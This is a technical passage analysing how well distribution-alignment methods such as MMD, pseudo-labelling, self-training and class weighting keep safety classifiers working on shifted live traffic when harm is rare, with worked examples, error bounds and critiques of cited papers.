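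Li and colleagues use the chi-square divergence, not MMD, to measure the difference between the joint distributions of features and labels. This divergence is the average ratio of the two densities over the training distribution, minus 1. They estimate the ratio with kernels that assign zero similarity to examples with different labels. They also describe earlier work in which Fang and colleagues used MMD to align the shared classes when the target contains unknown ones.

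In tests on six image datasets, the method's accuracy on unseen categories varied widely. On the office photographs, it put 89.0% of images from unseen categories in the unknown class and classified 93.4% of the other images correctly. On the benchmark that adapts from computer-generated images to real photographs, the figures were 52.6% and 75.5%. Li and colleagues did not test the method on safety classifiers either.

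The rule for unknown examples would need to change for a classifier with only two classes. A two-class support vector machine has a single boundary, so a text's score for one class is the negative of its score for the other, and the higher score is never below zero. A negative threshold, like those chosen on four of the six image datasets, would therefore set nothing aside.

A positive threshold would exclude texts close to the boundary, which are ambiguous but not necessarily new. A new scam written like an ordinary customer service message could lie far inside the harmless region and still be included in the alignment. Li and colleagues chose the threshold by grid search, and the best value ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across the datasets. Without labelled examples of the new harm, an operator would have little basis for choosing a threshold.

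## What do wrong pseudo-labels do to the alignment?

When harm is rare, most of the live texts that conditional alignment treats as harmful can be harmless, even if the classifier is good. Take one with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In a million live texts it flags:

| Prevalence | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
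| 0.45% | 3,600 | 9,955 | 27% |
| 0.04% | 320 | 9,996 | 3% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the traffic in every row is harmless. In the last row, harmful traffic is about as common as self-harm prompts were in OpenAI's 2022 sample.

Suppose the harmful live texts already match the harmful training texts perfectly, so the true distance for that class is zero. The measured distance is then

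(1 − precision) × MMD(harmful training texts, mistakenly flagged texts)

At 3% precision, this gap is 97% of the distance between harmful texts and the false alarms. Training penalises the gap, although nothing needed correcting. This can move the false alarms towards the harmful training texts. Because both datasets pass through the same network, it can also move harmful training texts towards harmless ones. The classification loss counteracts the second movement but has no direct effect on the first.

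### One round of the feedback loop

As in the earlier examples, one feature places harmless training texts at 0 and harmful ones at 4, and the classifier flags everything above 2. Of 10,000 live texts, 100 are harmful, a prevalence of 1%. Of these, 80 are at 4, as in training, and 20 are at 1, where the classifier misses them. The harmless texts include 299 news reports about crime. The classifier wrongly flags 99 of them, at 2.5, while the other 200 are just below the threshold, at 1.8. The remaining 9,601 harmless texts are at 0.

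The 179 flagged texts average 3.17, which is 0.83 below the harmful training texts. The false alarms cause the whole gap. Suppose the network treats all live texts above 1.5 as similar and can only shift them all by the same amount. To close the gap, it adds 0.83 to each. The 200 reports at 1.8 rise to 2.63, and the classifier now flags them too. The false positive rate goes from 1% to 3%, and precision falls from 45% to 21%.

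The harmless class does little to prevent this, because raising 200 reports changes the average of 9,821 texts by only 0.02. In the next round, the flagged texts average 3.28, which still leaves a gap of 0.72, so the network raises them again. Any harmless texts close to them will rise too.

In *Implicit Class-Conditioned Domain Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Jiang, Lao and colleagues (2020) warn that errors can accumulate in this way in methods that align class averages through pseudo-labels, and that neural networks' overconfidence makes the problem worse.

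The news reports also show why more traffic may not help. A shift tends to cause the same error on many similar texts, and these errors don't cancel out as random ones partly do. *Generative Pseudo-label Refinement for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) found that classifiers trained on pseudo-labels tend to learn such structured errors but cope well with the same amount of random label noise.

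### Average error and the rare class

Ott and Mutschler prove a stability theorem for their class-by-class alignment of time series. With two classes, their measure of pseudo-label error is

η = average over live texts of 2 × |s(x) − Q(1 | x)|

where s(x) is the classifier's probability that x is harmful and Q(1 | x) is the true one. If the kernel never exceeds κ, the measured discrepancy differs from the one with correct labels by at most a constant times κη.

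The published proof leaves out a step that matters for rare classes. It compares sums of the form E[s(x) φ(x)], while the method divides each sum by the class's total weight to get an average. For the harmful class, this division can raise the error in the class average to

√κ × η / q

where q is the prevalence. At 0.04% prevalence, that is 2,500 times η for a Gaussian kernel. The theorem survives because the method multiplies each class's squared distance by the class's estimated share, which cancels the 1/q. Its constant therefore doesn't depend on the class shares, but it covers only the weighted total. Zhu and colleagues' local MMD gives both classes equal weight, so the factor would remain.

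η can be small even when the harmful group is useless. In the last row of the table, the classifier is wrong on 1% of texts, so η is about 0.02 if every text has a definite correct label. Yet 97% of the texts in its harmful group are harmless. A classifier that called everything harmless would have an η of 0.0008, about 25 times lower, and would find no harmful texts. Ott and Mutschler also show that pseudo-labels change the estimated average loss by at most η times the largest possible loss. That average has the same weakness, because harmless texts dominate it.

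### Confidence thresholds

One remedy is to use only the pseudo-labels about which the classifier is confident, as Li and colleagues do, but the confidence threshold has to be extremely selective when harm is rare. At 0.04% prevalence, for 90% of the selected harmful labels to be correct, a harmful text must be about 22,500 times as likely as a harmless one to be selected as harmful. A threshold that keeps half of the harmful texts can therefore let through only one in 45,000 harmless texts. At 1% prevalence, it can let through one in 1,800.

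Filtering also changes the share of each class, as *Domain-Adaptive Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Image Classification* (2026) points out. If a filter keeps 90% of harmless texts and 40% of harmful ones, harmful texts fall from 1% of the data to 0.45%. The harmful texts that remain will mostly resemble known harms. New harms either drop out or, if the classifier is confident they are harmless, stay in with the wrong label.

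All this assumes that the classifier's confidence still indicates whether its labels are correct after the shift. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, which simulates what happens to a safety classifier when the language model that supplies its embeddings changes. They took 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and trained a logistic regression on embeddings from small Qwen models. They then kept the classifier fixed and altered the test comments' embeddings by adding random noise or a fixed vector, or by rotating them.

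The classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. At 90% confidence, it was right 56% of the time. A confidence threshold would therefore have let through many wrong pseudo-labels. Sahoo and colleagues explain that noise can flip the sign of a linear score without reducing its magnitude, and confidence depends only on the magnitude.

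The simulated drift was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They report the failure at a noise level of 0.02, which they equate with a rotation of about 1 degree. But independent noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. Since the embeddings have length 1, this noise rotates them by about 31 degrees. It is also puzzling that they report a collapse in AUC for the fixed vector. Adding the same vector to every embedding shifts all the scores of a linear classifier by nearly the same amount, which should leave the AUC almost unchanged.

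Confident errors were also more common with an instruction-tuned model than with a base model (42% against 35%), but the first model had 4 billion parameters and the second 0.6 billion, so size may explain the difference. According to an appendix, the simulation may not reflect real model updates. The study shows that confident errors can be common after a large shift, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in deployment.

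But evidence from real prompts is similar. The classifier in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* scored 7 to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts near 1, so a threshold of 0.9 would have kept them with the pseudo-label "harmful".

### Soft labels and balanced selection

Soft labels would give exactly the right class averages if every score equalled the true probability that the live text is harmful. A classifier trained on balanced data gives scores that are far too high for live traffic, but Bayes' rule can correct them. In the earlier batch with one harmful text at 0.9 and 127 harmless ones at 0.02, the harmful text had only 26% of the weight in the "harmful" average. Correcting the scores to a prevalence of 0.45% raises its weight to 77%. Correcting to a wrong prevalence of 2% would still raise it to 75%, so a rough estimate of the prevalence is enough here.

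This makes the correction well worth applying under label shift. It doesn't help with the news reports, whose scores are too high because harmless text has changed. Bayes' rule lowers their scores by the same amount as those of equally high-scoring harmful texts.

Another remedy is to select equal numbers of texts from each guessed class, but the number of harmful texts limits how well this works. Among 100,000 live texts at 0.04% prevalence, only 40 are harmful, so if an operator selects the 100 highest-scoring texts, at least 60 are harmless even with a perfect ranking.

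Jiang and colleagues use pseudo-labels less directly. Their method draws the same classes in equal numbers from both datasets, using pseudo-labels to choose the target examples, and then aligns the two batches as a whole. A wrong pseudo-label affects which examples enter a batch, but no term in the loss pulls the mislabelled example towards a particular class.

They tested this on pictures of 65 categories of everyday objects, in a version of the dataset where the most common categories in training are the rarest in the target. An adversarial method that aligned the datasets as a whole had an average accuracy of 55.4% across categories. Three ways of adding explicit class alignment gave between 55.1% and 55.4%, so using pseudo-labels this way did not improve accuracy. Balancing the categories in batches from both datasets raised accuracy to 61.7%. About half of that gain needs no pseudo-labels,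 since balancing only the training batches gave 58.5%. In the same comparison, the deep adaptation network, which uses ordinary MMD, scored 52.9%, against 52.8% without adaptation.

For a safety classifier, balanced selection still depends on precision. Half of each training batch would be harmful, but with the classifier from the table, the matching live batch would be only about 22% harmful at 1% prevalence and less than 2% harmful at 0.04%. Aligning those batches as a whole would again match harmful texts with harmless ones.

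### Using guessed labels only to choose a model

Pseudo-labels do less damage if they are not used in the alignment. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (Weill and Wang, 2026) uses them only to choose how smooth a classifier should be. The method covers kernel logistic regression, where a penalty keeps the fitted function from varying too abruptly. The best penalty for live traffic may differ from the best one for the training data.

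The operator splits the labelled data in half and trains several candidates on the first half, each with a different penalty. A separate imputation model, trained on the second half, gives every live text a probability of being harmful. The operator then picks the candidate whose predictions have the lowest loss against those probabilities. Using hard labels instead would bias the choice towards candidates that give extreme probabilities even to ambiguous texts.

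The imputation model needs a very small penalty. This makes its guesses noisy, but the noise largely averages out over many live texts, unlike the systematic bias that too large a penalty causes. In a simulation, raising the penalty from 0.00001 to 0.001 increased the selected model's excess loss (its loss beyond that of the true probabilities) from 0.011 to 0.114.

On a dataset of 900 raisins of two varieties, with a shift created by selecting on one measurement, the method had an average loss of 0.428. Choosing the penalty on training data gave 0.502, kernel mean matching gave 0.469, and choosing the penalty with the true target labels gave 0.373.

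Weill and Wang prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the excess loss is at most of order

n_eff^(−2/3) + 1/n₀

for the least smooth kernels the theorem allows. Here n₀ is the number of live texts, and n_eff measures how well the labelled examples cover the ways in which live texts vary. If no kind of text is more than B times as common in live traffic as in training, n_eff is at least n/B, where n is the number of labelled examples.

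The theorem requires pure covariate shift, training data that covers all live texts, and a true probability function that the kernel can represent. A balanced training set usually violates pure covariate shift, because harmful texts are much rarer in live traffic. The training data also may not cover a new kind of harm.

Even where the conditions hold, the bound applies to the average over all traffic. At a prevalence of 0.04%, a classifier that ignored the text and always answered "0.04%" would have an excess loss of at most 0.0035. That is less than a third of the best result in the simulation, so a guarantee would have to be much tighter to show that the classifier detects rare harms.

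### When can self-training improve on its teacher?

In self-training, a teacher classifier labels the live texts and a student learns from those labels. The student can become more accurate than the teacher if training also penalises it for giving similar texts different labels. This penalty is called consistency regularisation, and Ott and Mutschler use a version of it to stabilise their pseudo-labels.

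Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove when this works. Two texts count as neighbours if small changes, such as light rewording, could make them meet. The first condition is expansion: for any small set of texts within a class, the set together with its neighbours in that class must be at least c times as common as the set alone. A group of wrongly labelled texts then has enough correctly labelled neighbours to outvote it. The second is separation, which means that only a small share μ of texts can be changed slightly into a text of the other class. The student's error is then

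student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

The theorem requires c to be above 3 and the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of each class. Zhang and Ren's self-harm detector fails the second requirement on chatbot logs, where it missed 64% of the harmful texts.

A teacher with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate qualifies. It mislabels a fifth of the harmful class, which limits c to 5 in the formula, so the student's error is at most half the teacher's plus 2.5μ. At 1% prevalence and with perfect separation, the bound guarantees a student recall of only 40%, half the teacher's. At 0.04% prevalence, the bound allows an error of 0.5%, so a student could miss every harmful text and still satisfy it.

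Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, relax the demand on the teacher, which may be entirely wrong on live traffic. They divide the data into subpopulations, such as different kinds of scam. Each one in live traffic needs a counterpart in the training data with the same label, and the two must be connected through neighbours. On every training subpopulation, the teacher must give the correct label more often than any other, by a margin γ. Consistency then spreads the correct label from the training texts to the live ones. The error is at most

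max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ

where r is the largest factor by which any subpopulation is more common in live traffic than in training.

They tested the idea on images from 30 categories, with different subtypes of each category in the training and target data. A "dog" category, for example, might contain different breeds in each. Accuracy on the target data was 56.7% without adaptation, 61.0% and 64.0% with two adversarial alignment methods, and 72.6% with consistency regularisation. They used image features already trained to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same picture, which makes it easier for labels to spread.

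An old harm in new words could meet these conditions if the embedding model places the new wording near the old, but a harm with no counterpart in the training data cannot, because there is no correct label to spread. Cai and colleagues also note that their theorem allows some subpopulations to be entirely mislabelled, as long as they are small in total. A rare harm could be one of these subpopulations.

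The separation condition is the hardest to meet. When half of the training texts are harmful and almost all live texts are harmless, some harmless subpopulation must be at least about twice as common in live traffic as in training, so r is at least 2. The bound is then at least 48μ, even with a perfect teacher. For the bound to fall below a prevalence of 0.04%, at most about one text in 120,000 could have a near neighbour with the opposite label. Such pairs are probably far more common than that, because moderation decisions often depend on a single word or on who is speaking.

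## Under which assumptions is the error on live traffic bounded?

Alignment has guarantees of its own, also carried over from general machine learning. The standard one is

live error ≤ training error + B × MMD(P, Q) + λ

Training error here means the average error over the whole training distribution P. The constant B depends on the kernel and the classifiers. λ is the lowest sum of training error and live-traffic error that any single classifier can reach. Redko and colleagues give a version of the bound in which B is 1.

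### Deriving the bound

Let h(x) be the classifier's score, between 0 and 1, and let its error be the average of |h(x) − y|. Write h* for the classifier that reaches λ. Then

live error of h ≤ E_Q |h − h*| + live error of h*

E_Q |h − h*| ≤ E_P |h − h*| + B × MMD(P, Q)

E_P |h − h*| ≤ training error of h + training error of h*

Substituting each line into the one before it gives the bound. The first and last lines use the triangle inequality, by which the distance from h to the label is at most the distance from h to h* plus the distance from h* to the label. The middle line holds because MMD is the largest gap between the two distributions' averages of any function of norm at most 1, so the gap for a function of norm B is at most B times the MMD.

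The middle line holds only if |h − h*|, the disagreement between the two classifiers, lies in the kernel's function space and has norm at most B.

### What the function space leaves out

Flag-or-pass decisions fail this condition because they jump from 0 to 1, and the function space of a continuous kernel contains only continuous functions (Steinwart, 2020, *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces Cannot Contain all Continuous Functions*). The bound therefore applies to scores, and an operator has to convert it into a bound on decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, every wrong decision has a score error of at least 0.5, so the share of wrong decisions is at most twice the average score error. With a threshold of 0.9995, like the one in the WildChat experiment, a missed harmful text may have a score error of only 0.0005, so the factor rises from 2 to 2,000.

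Continuous scores can also violate the assumptions. Redko and colleagues require the loss to lie in the kernel's function space and to have the form |h − f|^q, where h and f are the scores of two classifiers. The loss must also be convex and satisfy the triangle inequality, which leaves only q = 1. But |h − f| has a kink wherever the two scores cross, and the Gaussian kernel's space contains no functions with kinks. With that kernel, the loss can meet the requirements only if one classifier never scores higher than the other. A Laplace kernel avoids the problem when the feature is a single number.

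Squared error is smooth, but it violates the triangle inequality. The squared error between 0 and 1 is 1, while the squared errors between 0 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 1 add up to only 0.5. *Scatter Component Analysis* (2015), which presents its result as the first adaptation bound based on MMD, nevertheless applies the inequality to squared error. It also assumes that the kernel's space contains every continuous function. Steinwart proves that this is impossible on any uncountable compact space, such as an interval.

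A result in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Minh, 2012) shows how the assumption can fail. The space of a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ contains a Gaussian bump only if the bump's width exceeds σ/√2. Squaring a bump of width σ gives one of width exactly σ/√2, so two classifiers can lie in the space even when their squared difference does not.

Two changes repair the argument. One is to compute MMD with the squared kernel, whose space does contain the squared differences. The other is to replace the triangle inequality with (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². If h and h* both have norm at most R, the result for squared error is

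live error ≤ 4 × training error + 8R² × MMD + 4λ

### How large the constant can be

The norm limits how steep a function can be. A function of norm R changes by at most R × √(2 − 2k(a, b)) between texts a and b, which is about R times their distance divided by the bandwidth σ when the texts are close. If a classifier's score goes from 0 to 1 between two texts a tenth of a bandwidth apart, R must therefore be at least 10. The constant 8R² is then at least 800, so the bound is uninformative unless MMD is below about 0.001. Safety classifiers probably need such steep changes, because a single word can decide whether a text is harmful.

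High dimension can make the constant much larger. Suppose h and h* disagree only around one kind of text, so that |h − h*| is a Gaussian bump of width s. In d dimensions its norm is

B = [s² / (σ √(2s² − σ²))]^(d/2)

For a bump 1.2 times as wide as the kernel, the constant is 1.3 in 10 dimensions and about 150 million in 768. Real embeddings vary along fewer directions, which should reduce the constant, but nobody can determine its value from the data.

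*Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016) derives a similar bound for causal inference, where the two datasets are treated and untreated patients. The constant usually can't be computed, so the paper absorbs it into the weight of the alignment term and tunes that weight. The paper also shows that shrinking the features raises the constant. In the running example, dividing all positions by ten reduced MMD² from 0.77 to 0.03. But a function that changes by 1 between the two training texts then needs a norm of at least 10, up from 1.1, so shrinking the features doesn't improve the guarantee.

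### Which terms unlabelled traffic reveals

An operator can estimate the training error from held-out labelled examples and MMD from unlabelled texts. With 10,000 texts each from the training data and live traffic, and a Gaussian kernel, the sampling terms in Redko and colleagues' version of the bound add about 0.07 at 95% confidence. A constant above 1 would multiply that amount.

λ is out of reach without live labels. Redko and colleagues call it the non-estimable term, and it can be large even when each dataset is easy on its own. It also need not be small under pure label shift. Suppose a type of ambiguous insult makes up 9% of harmful texts and 1% of harmless ones, with a balanced training set and a live prevalence of 2%. A classifier that flags these insults is wrong on 0.5% of training texts and 0.98% of live ones. One that lets them through does worse in total. These insults alone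 therefore raise λ to at least 1.5%, three quarters of the live prevalence.

λ also depends on the features, so alignment can raise it while lowering MMD. Long and colleagues put it inside a constant C in their bound for the deep adaptation network, and conclude that reducing MMD can lower the bound. That follows only if C stays the same while the features change.

### When both datasets follow the same labelling rule

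Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replace λ with a term that is easier to interpret. Let f_P(x) = P(1 | x) and f_Q(x) = Q(1 | x) be the labelling rules, meaning the probability that a text is harmful under each distribution. Their Theorem 4.1 states that

live error ≤ training error + d(P, Q) + min( E_P |f_P − f_Q|, E_Q |f_P − f_Q| )

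The distance d is the largest difference between the share of training texts and the share of live texts that fall into any region where two classifiers from a chosen class differ by more than some amount.

The last term is the average disagreement between the two labelling rules, measured on whichever dataset makes it smaller. Under covariate shift the rules are identical, so the term is zero. Under pure concept shift, d is zero but this term remains. For example, if a platform starts banning extreme dieting tips, which make up 0.5% of both datasets, the bound rises by 0.5 percentage points. A classifier that made no errors under the old policy would have an error of exactly 0.5% under the new one.

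Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for any class of classifiers, but the class must contain the labelling rules, or come close to them. For example, a class might have only two members, one that flags everything and one that flags nothing. Any two classifiers from this class disagree on every text or on none, so d is zero for any two datasets. If all training texts are harmless and all live texts are harmful, the classifier that flags nothing is right on every training text and wrong on every live text, yet under covariate shift the bound is still zero. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) makes the condition on the class explicit when it replaces λ with the error that one dataset's labelling rule makes on the other.

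The same argument works with MMD. Using f_P in place of h* in the derivation gives

live error ≤ training error + B × MMD(P, Q) + E_Q |f_P − f_Q|

where B is now the norm of |h − f_P|. Since f_P is the training data's own rule, labelled examples carry some information about this constant. *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) proves a bound of the same shape for graphs, using Wasserstein distance. It assumes one labelling rule for both datasets, so its only addition to the training error is the norm of the loss times the distance.

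For aligned features, covariate shift has to hold after the texts pass through the network. In the example with the drug sellers, one rule could label every text correctly before alignment, but after the wrong match, the labelling rules for the training data and the live traffic disagreed everywhere.

### Generalized label shift

Balanced training sets usually violate covariate shift. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, propose an assumption that allows the prevalence to change. Features z = g(x) satisfy generalized label shift if

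P(z | y) = Q(z | y) for both labels

Ordinary label shift requires the distribution of texts within each class to stay the same between the training data and live traffic. Here the wording may change, as long as the distribution of the network's features within each class stays the same.

A classifier that uses only these features keeps its recall and false positive rate exactly, whatever happens to the prevalence. Tachet des Combes and colleagues express the guarantee as

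training error + live error ≤ 2 × the larger of the training miss rate and false positive rate

For the self-harm detector, with a 4% miss rate and a 1.8% false positive rate on Reddit, the sum would be at most 8%. But its recall fell sharply on chatbot logs, so its features did not satisfy the assumption.

To find suitable features, Tachet des Combes and colleagues weight the training data by class to correct for label shift, and align the weighted training features with those from live traffic. They estimate the weights from the classifier's confusion matrix, as Lipton and colleagues do, but require them to be non-negative.

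The weighted match is necessary but not sufficient for generalized label shift. It becomes sufficient if the feature space splits into two regions, one containing all the harmful texts from both datasets and the other containing all the harmless texts. Matching the datasets within each region then matches each class. An operator can check this split on the training data but not on live traffic, which is unlabelled.

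If the split is imperfect, another of their theorems limits how far apart the classes can be. After a perfect weighted match, the total variation distance between a class's training features and its live features is at most

(w × training error + live error) / γ

where w is the larger class weight and γ is the share of the rarer class in live traffic. Take a balanced training set, a live prevalence of 1% and an error of only 0.1% on both datasets. The distance could still be 0.3, which allows recall to differ by 30 percentage points between them.

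### From overall error to missed harm

Any bound on overall error must likewise be divided by prevalence to bound the miss rate. For flag-or-pass decisions, missed harmful texts contribute the prevalence q times the miss rate to the live error, so if the live error is at most b, the miss rate is at most b/q. With b = 2% and q = 1%, this limit is 200%, which gives no guarantee on recall. The bound does limit false alarms, to about 2% of harmless texts.

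| Live prevalence | Miss rate that a 2% error bound allows | Error bound that guarantees 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 1% | any | 0.2% |
| 0.45% | any | 0.09% |
| 0.04% | any | 0.008% |

False alarms alone can push the standard bound on live error above the live prevalence, and the bound then doesn't limit how many positives the detector misses. The self-harm detector's error on Reddit was 2.8%, six times the live prevalence of 0.45%, so the bound would not constrain its recall even if MMD and λ were both zero. Weighting the training classes by the live prevalence lowers the training error to 1.8%, which is still four times the prevalence and consists almost entirely of false alarms.

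Applying the MMD argument to missed texts alone removes the false alarms but not the division. Under covariate shift,

live miss rate ≤ (p × training miss rate + B × MMD(P, Q)) / q

where p is the harmful share of the training data and B is the norm of f_P × (1 − h). With half of the training texts harmful, a 4% training miss rate and a live prevalence of 1%, the first term alone gives 200%.

A useful bound on recall has to compare harmful texts with harmful texts. Ott and Mutschler prove a bound on overall error by adding up one inequality per class, and the inequality for the harmful class is what an operator needs:

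live miss rate ≤ training miss rate + B × MMD(harmful training texts, harmful live texts)

Here "miss rate" means the average of 1 − h over harmful texts, and B is the norm of 1 − h. Dividing the right-hand side by 1 minus the threshold gives a bound on the share of harmful texts that the classifier misses. Neither prevalence nor λ appears in the bound, because every text in the comparison has the same label.

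But estimating the MMD in this inequality requires harmful live texts with true labels. Pseudo-labels cannot replace them, because the harmful group would then leave out the texts that the classifier misses. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 100 harmful texts means labelling about 10,000 random ones. The sampling noise in the MMD would then be of order 0.1, and the inequality multiplies that noise by B. With the same 100 texts, the operator could count how many the classifier flags, which would estimate a recall near 80% to within about 8 percentage points.

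### What each assumption guarantees

| Assumption | Method | Guarantee | Can unlabelled data check the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier does well on both datasets (small λ) | Marginal alignment | Live error ≤ training error + B × MMD + λ | No. It gives MMD, but not λ |
| Covariate shift in the features | Marginal alignment or reweighting | Live error ≤ training error + B × MMD | No. It can check overlap, but not the labelling rule |
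| Label shift | Class weighting | Recall and false positive rate carry over at a fixed threshold | Partly. A mismatch after weighting refutes it, but a match does not confirm it |
| Generalized label shift | Class weighting and alignment of the weighted features | Recall and false positive rate carry over for a classifier on those features | Partly, in the same way |
| Harmful texts have similar features in both datasets | Conditional alignment | Live miss rate ≤ training miss rate + B × MMD between the harmful classes | No. It needs true labels for harmful live texts |

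## When must alignment fail, however much traffic is collected?

Suppose that 5% of live traffic consists of messages advertising a new investment club, and that the training data contains nothing like them. In one possible world the club is genuine and the messages are harmless. In another it is a fraud and they are harmful. The labelled training data and the unlabelled traffic are the same in both worlds, so a method that uses only these returns the same classifier in both. If that classifier flags a share s of the messages, its errors on them are

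5% × s of traffic if the club is genuine, and 5% × (1 − s) if it is a fraud

These add up to 5%, so in one of the two worlds the classifier errs on at least 2.5% of traffic. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the average errors still add up to 5%.

For a safety classifier the damage can be larger than 2.5% suggests. Say another 1% of traffic is harmful in a familiar way, and the classifier handles everything except the club messages perfectly:

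| | Club is genuine | Club is a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier passes the messages | No errors | Recall 17% |
| Classifier flags the messages | Precision 17% | No errors |

More traffic gives a better estimate of how common the messages are and how they vary, but no amount of it shows whether the club is genuine. Assuming covariate shift doesn't help, because the training data has no such messages and the assumption holds whether or not the club is genuine. If all the messages advertise the same club, one correct label would be enough to tell.

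Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) state in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that if two classifiers both fit the labelled data, the unlabelled data and the assumptions, but disagree on live texts, the correct live labels cannot be identified. Users who adapt to a filter cause conditional shift, so new texts without a labelled counterpart tend to keep appearing in live traffic.

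### Perfect alignment with the labels reversed

Alignment can also cause failure on a problem that one classifier could have solved. Zhao and colleagues show this with an example in which each text is a single number. Training texts are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are harmful. Live texts are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are harmful. A classifier that flags everything between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either dataset.

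Now let the network add 1 to every training text and subtract 1 from every live text. A single network can do both, because the datasets don't overlap. Both now spread evenly between 0 and 1, and MMD is zero for every kernel. But harmful training texts lie above ½ and harmful live texts lie below it. At any point, a classifier is right about one dataset and wrong about the other, so

training error + live error = 1

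for every classifier on these features. A training error of 3% means a live error of 97%. In terms of the standard error bound, alignment has raised λ, the lowest combined error of any single classifier, from 0 to 1.

The network could instead subtract each live text's value from 2, which puts the harmful ones above ½, next to the harmful training texts. As in the drug-seller example, MMD is zero for both the right match and the wrong one.

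A network can make the same mistake by keeping the wrong feature. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two features, only one of which determines the label. In moderation, the features might be whether a message uses slang and whether it offers drugs for sale, with only the offer making it harmful. Half of the training messages are drug offers in slang, and the other half are harmless messages in standard English. In live traffic, half of the messages are drug offers in standard English, and the other half are harmless messages in slang.

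A network that keeps only the slang feature classifies the training data perfectly. Half the messages in each dataset use slang, so the MMD is zero, but the network misclassifies every live message. A network that keeps only the offer feature also has zero training error and zero MMD, and it classifies all the live messages correctly. The paper's text attributes both outcomes to the same feature, but this is a misprint.

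### When the harmful share differs

In both examples, half of the texts in each dataset are harmful. If the harmful shares differ, complete alignment causes errors for a simpler reason. Let p and q again be the harmful shares of the training data and live traffic. Once the features have the same distribution in both datasets, any classifier that uses them flags the same share r of each.

Within a dataset, the flagged share minus the harmful share equals the false alarms minus the misses. The error is the false alarms plus the misses, so it is at least as large as the gap between the two shares:

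training error ≥ |r − p| and live error ≥ |r − q|

Adding these gives

training error + live error ≥ |p − q|

If half the training set but only 1% of live traffic is harmful, and alignment makes their feature distributions identical, a classifier's training and live error rates add up to at least 0.49. A classifier that makes no training errors then flags half of live traffic, so at most 2% of the texts it flags are harmful.

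The limit would allow a classifier with a training error of 49% to make no live errors, which are the errors an operator cares about. But the labels that guide training all come from the training data, so training pushes towards low training error and high live error instead. Raising the threshold afterwards is unlikely to help much. If the harmful live texts are spread evenly through the half of traffic that the classifier flags, a threshold that flags only 1% of traffic catches 2% of the harmful texts.

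The same reasoning covers partial alignment. If the classifier's score function has norm B in the kernel's function space, its average scores on the two datasets differ by at most B × MMD. Measuring error as the average distance between score and label,

training error + live error ≥ |p − q| − B × MMD(P, Q)

Both errors in the example can therefore be small only if B × MMD is near or above 0.49. A classifier that works well on both datasets needs features whose distributions differ between them.

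*On Label Shift in Domain Adaptation via Wasserstein Distance* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this result for any number of classes, using a Wasserstein distance instead of MMD. With two classes and complete alignment, it gives the same limit of |p − q|.

An earlier limit, Theorem 4.3 of Zhao and colleagues, is

training error + live error ≥ ½ × (distance between class shares − distance between features)²

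and applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances. To compute one, take each distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the midpoint of the two, average the results and take the square root. With complete alignment and shares of 50% and 1%, this limit is only about 0.14, compared with 0.49 from the simple argument. Zhao and colleagues point out that their limit is not always the tightest. In their example on the line it is zero, although the errors add up to 1. The simple limit is zero there too, because the harmful shares are equal.

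Zhao and colleagues also used adversarial alignment to train networks to transfer between three collections of digit images, which contain the ten digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the target collection rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept rising. They attribute the fall to the different proportions, but alignment could also produce this curve by matching some digits with the wrong ones.

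Johansson and colleagues tested the effect of class shares more directly by removing one digit after another from the target data. When training and target images came from the same collection, adversarial alignment did steadily worse as more digits were removed. When the target digits had photographs as backgrounds, alignment helped while the class shares were similar, but once enough digits were removed it did no better than training without it. Refitting only the output layer using target labels brought the error almost as low as that of a network trained entirely on labelled target data, so the features had lost little of the information needed to tell the digits apart.

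A low MMD is also weak evidence that a problem is solvable. Johansson and colleagues give another example with two problems. In the first, the training data covers all the target data, while in the second it leaves part of it uncovered. The Gaussian MMD is smaller in the second problem, even though only the first meets the conditions for learning the target labels.

### Why class weighting escapes this limit

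Weighting the classes inside the alignment term removes the difference in harmful shares. In the example with shares of 50% and 1%, the weighted training data is also 1% harmful, so the features can match completely while the classifier flags the harmful 1% of both datasets. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) lists versions of this weighted alignment that use MMD, adversarial training and optimal transport, the optimisation problem behind Wasserstein distance.

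The limit still applies to the weighted data, so a wrong prevalence estimate restores part of it. If harmful texts make up a share q′ of the weighted training data, the weighted training error and the live error add up to at least |q′ − q|. In the earlier example, drift in harmless texts raised the estimate from 2% to 4.8%, which makes the limit 2.8 percentage points, more than the true prevalence.

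Class weighting doesn't prevent reversed labels either. In the example on the line, the harmful share is 50% in both datasets, so every weight is 1 and the weighted method is identical to the unweighted one.

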